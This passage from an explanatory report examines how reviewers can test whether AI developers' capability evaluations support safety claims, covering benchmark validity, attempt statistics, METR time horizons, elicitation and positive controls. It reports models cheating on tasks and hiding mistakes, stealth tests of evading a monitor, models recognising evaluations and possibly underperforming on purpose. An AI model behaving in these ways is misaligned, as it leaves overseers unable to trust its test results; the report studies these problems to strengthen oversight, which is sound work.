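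Discriminant validity is probably harder to show for AI models, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. If scores on the virology quiz also correlated at 0.72 with scores on a mathematics test, the shared ability might be general competence and have little to do with virology. A developer that reports only that its biology tests agree with one another has not ruled this out.

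*Predictive validity*, the degree to which scores predict real outcomes, is the kind of validity that matters most for a safety claim. Evidence of it is scarce in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, who observed that models were improving on biology benchmarks but that it remained unclear whether they helped novices do more than they could with the internet alone.

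In a 2025 laboratory study known as the Active Site study, models did not give novices an advantage, although models of the same period matched or beat experts on several biology tests. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In this case the tests would have made the models look more dangerous than they were, but the result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

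A test can also fail to predict harm because it measures behaviour that users can change. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they could do cheaply with further training. The results may have been accurate for the model as Meta released it, but they were a poor guide to the risk.

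### What 445 benchmarks provided

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators supply evidence that their tests measure the claimed capability. Their 29 expert reviewers examined papers from leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
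| Compared the benchmark with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Made a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users wanted. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27.0%, the creators drew at least some tasks from easily available data. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on them would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

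The review of academic papers excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not show how often developers' own safety tests have these faults. But it shows that publication at a leading conference is weak evidence of a test's validity. A file that describes a test as "a peer-reviewed benchmark" still needs an explanation of why the test suits the claim.

Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Its creators also presented it as a way to probe reasoning, but Bean and colleagues wanted a clearer account of how the problems relate to logical reasoning in general. The same scores can therefore be good evidence for one claim and doubtful evidence for another, so a file that calls a test "validated" should state which claim the test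 was validated for.

### How the reviewers weighed DeepMind's tests

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case is the most detailed public example of checking this step for a frontier model's inability claim. Six reviewers, with backgrounds including safety engineering, AI governance and AI evaluation, each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

They assessed each group of tests on three questions. *Proxy validity* is whether the tasks reasonably stand in for the ability. *Benchmark performance* is whether the results reliably show that the model did badly on those tasks. *Transfer* is whether doing badly on them means that the model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment. They rated support as strong, moderate, weak or neutral, with a separate category for evidence against the claim.

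| Ability | Proxy validity | Benchmark performance | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Weak | Moderate | Weak |

Overall, they found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. The safety argument depends on the claims that the model lacked these abilities in deployment, and they found only weak support for those.

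Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, act on it and hide what it had done. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A third test was a long strategic task that even a very stealthy model could fail through poor planning.

The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models influenced people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. But this could reflect the models' persuasiveness or the time pressure on those people, so it is not clear evidence of stealth either.

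The eleven situational awareness tests were less varied than their number suggested. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file to finish a task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. DeepMind described situational awareness as including knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking new information, but had not argued that the tests covered all three.

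The model could also have failed for reasons other than a poor understanding of its situation. It might have been bad with software tools, given up too soon, or chosen not to act, perhaps to hide its ability. DeepMind acknowledged that deliberate underperformance was possible, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

DeepMind cited evidence for its claims without explaining how the evidence supported them. For example, it claimed that the tests reflected the stealth needed in the real world, and cited the tests themselves as evidence. The reviewers wanted an explanation of why the tests reflected it. A reviewer of any assurance file can look for this kind of explanation between the results and the conclusion, and it would often take only a paragraph to write.

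### Why the reviewers published no likelihoods

The reviewers chose not to express their verdicts as likelihood ratios, meaning how many times more probable the results are if a claim is true than if it is false. They thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related to treat as independent. They also thought that the main disagreements were about construct validity and transfer, and that more precise arithmetic would not settle them.

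Failures on overlapping tests are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by 2¹¹, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by only 8. The result depends on how many tests count as distinct and on the factor of two, which was a guess. A published figure would have looked like a measurement but rested on these two judgements.

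The two team members who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful because it made them examine each test from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

### How much weight the review deserves

The verdicts of "moderate" and "weak" are also expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often this team's judgements are right. The team's qualifications should not settle the matter, just as those of a developer's experts should not. Its reasons are more valuable because other people can check them. DeepMind published its tests, so anyone can see whether nine of them depend on a configuration file.

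DeepMind had already listed several of the weaknesses, warning for example that the tests might be too hard or too specific. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or intended it as research, and they applied the stricter standard appropriate to deployment. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have published a reply.

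### Unexplained thresholds in 2025

DeepMind's safety case at least set out an argument that outsiders could examine, which developers' ordinary reports often did not. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seldom explained why their biology and cybersecurity results implied safety or what results would change their minds.

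| Developer | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its model o3 nearly reached the ceiling of one test and matched or beat experts on three others. OpenAI placed it just short of giving novices meaningful help, without explaining how it had decided. | Its Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI did not state what score would indicate danger. |
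| Google DeepMind | It reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison. | The scores were low enough to suggest safety, but it did not state its thresholds. |
| Anthropic | It gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. | It reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. The earlier model had already passed two of the three. |

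AI Lab Watch also criticised the companies for weak elicitation, which could have made the scores too low. But even perfect elicitation would not have shown how a given score related to harm.

This analysis comes from one critic, AI Lab Watch, and part of it goes further than the evidence allows. AI Lab Watch thought o3's results suggested that the model had dangerous biological capabilities. The Active Site study is a reason for caution about that inference, because good test scores need not translate into help for novices. OpenAI's conclusion about o3 may have been right, but readers could not tell from the report why OpenAI had reached it.

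The main finding is easier to confirm because it matches what Reed and colleagues found when they applied STREAM to the same three developers' reports from that spring.

### What has improved by late 2026

OpenAI now publishes a threshold of 80% for Rosalind's biological risk test, so readers can see whether a score falls above or below it and how the treatment of refusals affects the score. According to Infobae, the model passed the High thresholds on three of four evaluations after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI kept the model's High classification. OpenAI states that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the model's ability to cause biological harm.

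These results support a decision to apply stronger safeguards. They provide much less support for the same release's inability claim that the model is below the Critical threshold. A score above the High threshold does not show how far the model is from Critical, so readers need separate tests for that claim.

OpenAI has also begun to explain why it chose some of its proxies. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its explanation of EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI argues that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, and believes that accurate and novel methods are a useful proxy for that creativity. It grades accuracy and novelty separately, so a reader can distinguish between a model that reproduces a known method well and one that invents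 a new method.

In another new test, Bio-Probe, a model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model can't have read the answers in a published paper. The score depends on how real experiments turned out, but 21 results can give only a rough estimate. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory, and its reason for using EUREKA-Bench is still a belief about what the test measures. But stating that belief is better than giving no reason, because other people can test it.

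Anthropic has changed a risk assessment in response to evidence. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it rated the overall alignment risk (the risk from a model pursuing unintended aims) as very low, partly because it judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised this rating from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

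Comparing a new model with an earlier one can be reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the evidence about the earlier model. AI Lab Watch had criticised a weaker version of this argument, in which Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Anthropic had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so the comparison did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The comparison with Fable 5 avoids this mistake, but a reviewer should still check whether anything has since cast doubt on that model's assessment.

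*Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a move away from pass-or-fail capability thresholds towards overall assessments of risk. Relying more on judgement may have been sensible, since the model saturated many of the tests. But readers cannot tell what result would have changed the verdict, a problem thezvi also identified with Mythos 5.2.

### Why qualified authors and second reviewers are not enough

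A developer that has not shown how a test score relates to a harm may instead point out that a leading virologist wrote the test or that a second expert approved it. The virologist's involvement is useful evidence about the test's content. Paskov and colleagues list expert input among the practices that can help a test represent a real-world risk, along with clear definitions of the risk, strong elicitation and records of how the test differs from the real setting.

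However, the link between score and harm depends on what happens when people use the model. A virologist who has trained students for 20 years knows where beginners go wrong, but may never have watched a beginner work with this model. She might reasonably expect anyone helped by a model that scores 85% on her quiz to succeed. The Active Site study gives reason to doubt such expectations.

A second reviewer can catch questions that are wrong or irrelevant, but knows no more than the first about how novices perform. Experts may also disagree about validity. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time.

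Expert opinion is more useful when it supports caution. In August 2026, OpenAI cited expert assessments alongside test results when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. One well-founded doubt is enough to justify that conclusion. To rule the capabilities out, an expert would have to know that a model with these scores cannot do the harm, which again requires evidence about outcomes.

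Some of the missing evidence is fairly easy to collect. The developer could give the virology quiz to experienced laboratory workers and to people who have only read about the subject. If the readers do as well as the laboratory workers, the quiz does not measure practical skill, whoever wrote it.

Comparing several models' scores with what novices achieve using each model would provide better evidence. In an invented example, 10% of novices complete a harmless laboratory project with the internet alone.

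| Model | Quiz score | Novices who succeed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 11% |
| C | 75% | 10% |
| D | 85% | 13% |
| E | 88% | 31% |

If a new model scored 60% on this quiz, these results would give the developer some reason to believe that it offers novices little help. A score of 86% would not be reassuring, because D and E score almost the same on the quiz even though E helps novices far more. No expert could have found that difference by reading the questions. The developer could use the table to justify a threshold of 80% as an early warning.

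Five models are too few to set a threshold precisely, and a new model might break the pattern by coaching people better without knowing more virology. The developer would therefore need to repeat the trial periodically with newer models, including some that score below the threshold.

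## Checking that the tests cover enough

A test can measure the right capability and still sample too little of it to support an inability claim. The earlier example of 40 one-hour hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, has this problem, because a criminal who has the model for three weeks faces none of those limits. A reviewer can ask four questions to compare the test with what such a user could do.

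| Question | What the developer tested | What a determined user could do |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did the model get? | One per task | Hundreds |
| How long and varied were the tasks? | 40 tasks of up to an hour | An intrusion that takes three weeks |
| How strong was the elicitation? | A standard prompt and a command line | Custom tools, better prompts, further training |
| Does the tested system match the one in use? | The March version, without web search | The September version, with web search |

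The questions need separate answers because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer could run the one-hour tasks a thousand times and learn very little about the three-week intrusion.

### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose the model fails all 40 tasks. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

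(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 40 failures, it gives 7.5%, close to the exact bound of 7.2%. If the true rate were above 7.2%, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

At a rate of 7.2%, a user who makes 50 independent attempts has a 97.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for tests of other sizes.

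| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 97.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 77.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The upper bound is the highest success rate that the result leaves reasonably open, not an estimate of the model's ability, which may be zero. Lower rates can matter too. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 40 tasks about 67% of the time, and a user making 50 attempts with it would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

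The number of attempts a reviewer should assume depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a computer system can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked, and can use software to make hundreds of attempts overnight. A novice following laboratory advice may need weeks to find out that an attempt failed, so it would be unrealistic to assume 50 attempts.

The file should also state how the developer combined the attempts into a score. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges and that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 in its cybersecurity tests. When a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, the cautious choice is to count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

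Some scores understate what a model can do. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 91%, and the share of questions it got right at least once could be close to 100%. The strict score was appropriate for OpenAI's purpose, which was to advertise reliability, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

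### Why ten tasks run four times are not forty tasks

A developer can also reach 40 attempts by running ten tasks four times each. The log will show 40 runs, but 40 failures on ten tasks are weaker evidence than 40 failures on different tasks.

Suppose a model always solves 20% of the tasks in some field and never solves the rest. If the developer picks ten tasks at random, the model has a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) of solving none of them. Running each task more times doesn't change that chance, but using 40 different tasks lowers it to about 0.01%.

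Real models come fairly close to that consistency. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task. If a developer runs each task k times, the runs are worth roughly

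total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, METR's description implies a ρ of about 0.67. Ten tasks run four times would then be worth about 13 independent runs, and the upper bound after 40 failures would be about 20% instead of 7.2%. This is a rough guide, because ρ may be different for another model or for harder tasks.

Repeated runs still show how a model would do for someone who keeps trying the same target, and they can reveal rare successes that a single run would miss. That person's 50 attempts at one target are not independent either, so 97.6% is too high if the model can never break into that target. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task.

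### How long the tasks are

METR maintains the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on a suite of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

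P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, even if the model would need only ten minutes.

METR can estimate h only if the suite includes tasks the model fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated h for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

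The problem is worse for inability claims than for most other uses of the measure. A lower limit such as "at least 16 hours" may be enough for someone who wants to know what a model can do, but a developer claiming that a model can't carry out a month-long research project needs an upper limit, which a suite with so few long tasks can't provide.

### One model with three estimates

In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and got three very different results, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

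| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

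No way of counting runs in which the model cheats is clearly right, because such a run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, which is the dangerous error when a developer claims that a model can't do something. A developer who quoted only "11.3 hours, measured by METR" would be reporting a real number from a respected evaluator but omitting the most important information, which is how the cheating runs were counted.

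METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both concern what models can do, so METR was not substituting procedural records for measurement. However, this evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because OpenAI supplied the scores itself and the trend is informative only if the new model follows it.

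### METR's November update

METR has since revised its tests, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the headline result that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

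The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite, and a reviewer should check which suite a file relies on. If it relies on the new one, it also helps to know whether METR measured or estimated the length of the longest tasks, because timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is expensive and METR already used estimates for some tasks in the older suite.

In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

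Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer could fill a suite with tasks from 2 to 30 minutes long and describe it as covering a wide range, even though most of the tasks are about equally hard for models.

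### How varied the tasks are

The range of a test depends on the fields it covers as well as the length of its tasks. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A high or low score in one field is poor evidence of how well a model will do in another.

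Most of METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check. Models do worse on messier work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the suite greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. He estimates that models complete 80% of real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

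Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Still, the data come from real work and give good reason to doubt that a model with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week.

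Time horizons are a much weaker reason to believe that a model can't do something dangerous. An employer needs a model that succeeds most of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours. METR's curve through those two points predicts a success rate of about 17% on a task that takes a person 80 hours. Ten independent attempts would then have an 84% chance of at least one success. Correlated runs would lower this figure, and the curve is unreliable so far beyond the data, but a reader who saw only the 80% horizon of 4 hours would not learn of the risk at all.

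### How much elicitation can change a score

In June 2025, AI Lab Watch collected three cases in which different testers, or the same testers using a different method, got very different scores. All three involve models that are now obsolete.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.24 (Anthropic, testing Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 0.51 (METR, testing the older Sonnet 3.6) | The testers and their setup |
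| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | More attempts |
| A set of cybersecurity tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) | Better elicitation |

In the first case, Anthropic also tested Sonnet 3.6, which scored 0.21. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.03 higher in the same setup, while Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.30 higher in METR's setup than in Anthropic's. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's results could easily have mistaken a limit of the setup for a limit of the model.

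DeepMind's case shows how much the number of attempts can change a result. If its score were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would raise it from 0.15 to about 0.73.

In the third case, the model did not have dangerous cybersecurity capabilities even with better elicitation. Meta's conclusion was right, but the tests it cited did not support that conclusion. The three cases can't show how much developers underestimate their models today, partly because AI Lab Watch chose them as examples of poor practice.

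A reviewer can judge elicitation better from a record of how the score changed than from a list of techniques. If successive rounds of work on the prompts and tools raised the score from 20% to 31% to 38%, another round would probably have raised it again. Scores of 36%, 38% and 38% would be some evidence that those methods had reached their limit, though a new method might still do better.

METR sets a useful example. It adjusts the prompts and agent software on a small set of development tasks, then measures the model on a separate set so that the adjustments are not tailored to the test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, since a model that runs out can look incapable of the task.

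Published reports often leave out the methods used to elicit a model's capabilities. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but when the Future of Life Institute compared reports on eight companies' 2025 models, it found no mention of elicitation methods for five of them. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI listed several methods and stated that it had applied them where relevant. It did not specify which evaluations had used which methods, so a reader could not tell whether a low score came from a test with strong elicitation.

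### Positive controls

Elicitation can fail unnoticed because a broken tool and an incapable model can both lead to a score of zero. Running the same test on something known to have the capability, as a positive control, helps tell these cases apart, because it should score above zero if the test works.

People with the relevant skill are the obvious controls, and METR's human testers partly serve as them. They receive roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, so their successes show that a task is possible. But a person doesn't need a good prompt, and can work around a fault that would stop a model, such as a command that returns its output in a confusing format. Human controls therefore test the tasks better than they test the elicitation.

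To check the elicitation, the developer needs a control model that is known to have the capability. It could use an older model that has already shown the capability elsewhere, or train a copy of the new model until it can do the task and confirm this independently. The control's capability should also be close to the threshold, because a test that detects a highly capable hacking model might still miss one that is just good enough to be dangerous.

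The number of controls limits what they can show, by the same arithmetic as for failed attempts. If the test detects ten out of ten capable models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. The developer would need 59 detections out of 59 to show a rate of at least 95%, and few developers will have 59 suitable models. A few controls can expose a broken test, but the reviewer shouldn't accept them as proof that the test rarely misses capable models.

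### When a model recognises a test

Positive controls also can't rule out that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware it was in an evaluation than GPT-6 Astra.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, this casts much more doubt on a low score than on a high one. Recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve a difficult task unless it cheats, so an honest success still shows that it has the ability. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it did not use it. If humans and older models passed the same test easily, that would confirm that the test works for those who try, but not that the new model tried.

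More attempts don't solve this problem, because the same tendency could affect every run. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of models have some capability and that 10% of those would hide it throughout the test. Even after an unlimited number of failures, the chance that a model has the capability is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70) = 4.1%

The formula for zero successes would put the model's success rate at almost zero, because it assumes that a capable model would eventually succeed on the test.

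A model's awareness that it is being tested is not evidence that it underperformed. When GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, thezvi worried about deliberate underperformance, but acknowledged that the worry was more general than a response to those scores. A small drop could easily be chance. OpenAI had also classified the model as High in biology, so that classification did not depend on a low score.

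METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, including cheating and hiding its mistakes, was fairly open, and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer relying on low scores for bad behaviour should at least report how often the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and whether its scores were lower in those runs.

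### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Users get a model together with its tools, memory, safeguards and spending limits, and any of these can affect what it can do. Testing the same model version is therefore not enough. For example, a model that fails a research task without web search might succeed with it.

The right system to test also depends on the claim. A developer that claims its safeguards prevent harm should test the model with those safeguards. If it claims instead that the model is unable to cause harm, it should test a version that rarely refuses, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which lets an evaluator examine the two claims separately.

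Sometimes part of a model's test results comes from a different model. In OpenAI's November comparison of Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113. IBTimes UK reports that the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. Excluding them was reasonable, since the results belonged partly to another model. But nobody knows how Fable alone would have done on those tasks, so its score on the full set could fall anywhere in a range of 7.4 percentage points. Whether the missing tasks could have erased OpenAI's reported lead of 5.5 points depends on Fable's score on the other 113.

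A company's most capable system may not be public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation found that Anthropic was speeding up its research with unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Tests of Anthropic's public models can't support a claim about what its internal models can do. If a file makes claims about risks inside the company, the reviewer should look for tests of the models that employees use.

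### Why following a protocol does not reveal its gaps

The developer in the hacking example might have a flawless record of following its protocol, which called for 40 tasks, one attempt at each, a standard prompt and the March version of the model. A supervisor ticked off every step, and an outside observer confirmed that nobody had deviated from the plan.

A checklist like this comes from the protocol, so it can only show whether the testers carried out the protocol's steps. If the protocol left out long tasks or repeated attempts, the checklist has no boxes for them, and a reviewer can't find the omission by comparing the log with the protocol.

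Strict compliance can even make the test worse. Suppose a tester notices that the model keeps failing because it has no way to save its notes, and gives it a notepad. This improves the elicitation but is recorded as a deviation, so a team that ignored the problem would have fewer deviations on record.

A developer's protocol can require testers to look for gaps, for example by reading the failed runs, as METR does to find spurious failures. This helps, and the record will show that someone looked, but the reviewer still needs the findings, such as how many runs failed because a tool was missing and what the model scored after the testers supplied it.

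To find gaps the developer missed, the reviewer should ask for the protocol itself and compare it with what users can do. In this example, someone who knows that attackers have weeks and can make hundreds of attempts would see within a few minutes of reading the protocol that the test falls short.

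## Finding the substitution in a file

A reviewer rarely has time to examine every test in a long assurance file. Six quicker checks can show where a developer has offered records in place of a result, and so which parts deserve a closer look.

| Check | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Strike out every sentence about people, approvals and procedures, and see whether the claim still stands. | Follows from the way Hawkins separates risk arguments from confidence arguments |
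| 2. Suppose the model had the capability, and ask which documents would read differently. | *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks this about test results; asking it about records is an extension |
| 3. Trace each expression of confidence to a number, and the number to tasks. | The reporting criteria of McCaslin and colleagues cover most of the trail |
| 4. Compare the dates of the thresholds, the results, the sign-offs and the final version. | McCaslin and colleagues ask about thresholds and versions; adding the sign-offs is an extension |
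| 5. Ask what result would have changed the conclusion. | Published in both of those review methods |
| 6. Put a known faulty test or a positive control through the review process. | Applies the idea of a positive control to the reviewers |

### Striking out the people

A claim about a model needs support from something the model did. Hawkins similarly requires every claim in the core of a safety case to concern the system or its parts, and everything cited there to have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. Evidence about staff and process belongs in separate arguments, each attached to the item it supports. A reviewer can apply this rule to a developer's file by crossing out the evidence about staff and process under each claim about the model. If nothing remains under a claim, the developer relied on records alone to support it.

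The struck-out part can be very long because it is easy to write. *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety argument with more than 500 elements for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage by its own beam. Joyce and colleagues observe that an argument from process can be written "with little or no understanding of the technical design", whereas arguing from the design took people who understood how it controls risk. In an AI file, someone who had never seen the model's output could write the biographies, the summary of the protocol and the list of approvals.

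A reviewer who crosses out every description of procedure can remove too much. "The model had one attempt at each task" describes a procedure, but the score means little without it. The reviewer should keep anything that identifies which model was tested and under what conditions, such as its version, tools, time limit and number of attempts. The reviewer should also keep an expert panel's predictions if someone has measured how often the panel is right. It would also be a mistake to trust whatever remains. A score on the virology quiz would remain, but that shows only that the file contains a measurement.

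Afterwards, the reviewer puts the sentences back one at a time, each beside the result it supports. Hawkins's example of an insulin pump shows which worries records can settle. If the worry is that the design document doesn't match the manufactured pump, evidence about how people prepare and update the document is suitable. If the worry is that someone might modify the pump and make it unsafe, the developers need test results showing that it is tamper-proof. If someone reports allergic reactions to the pump's materials and the official hazard list doesn't include them, the list was incomplete no matter how carefully people compiled it. In an AI file, a substitution is most likely where a sentence about expertise has no result to go beside.

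The reader can also check here which facts about the evaluators are missing. Few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues studied disclosed how developers chose and paid the evaluators, and a list of their degrees doesn't show whether an evaluator's next contract depends on the findings.

### Supposing the model had the capability

For the next check, the reviewer lists the documents in the file and marks each "same" or "different", depending on whether it would read differently if the model could do what the developer says it can't. Biographies and protocols nearly always get "same". Minutes written after the results may get "different", but only if the results would have been different too.

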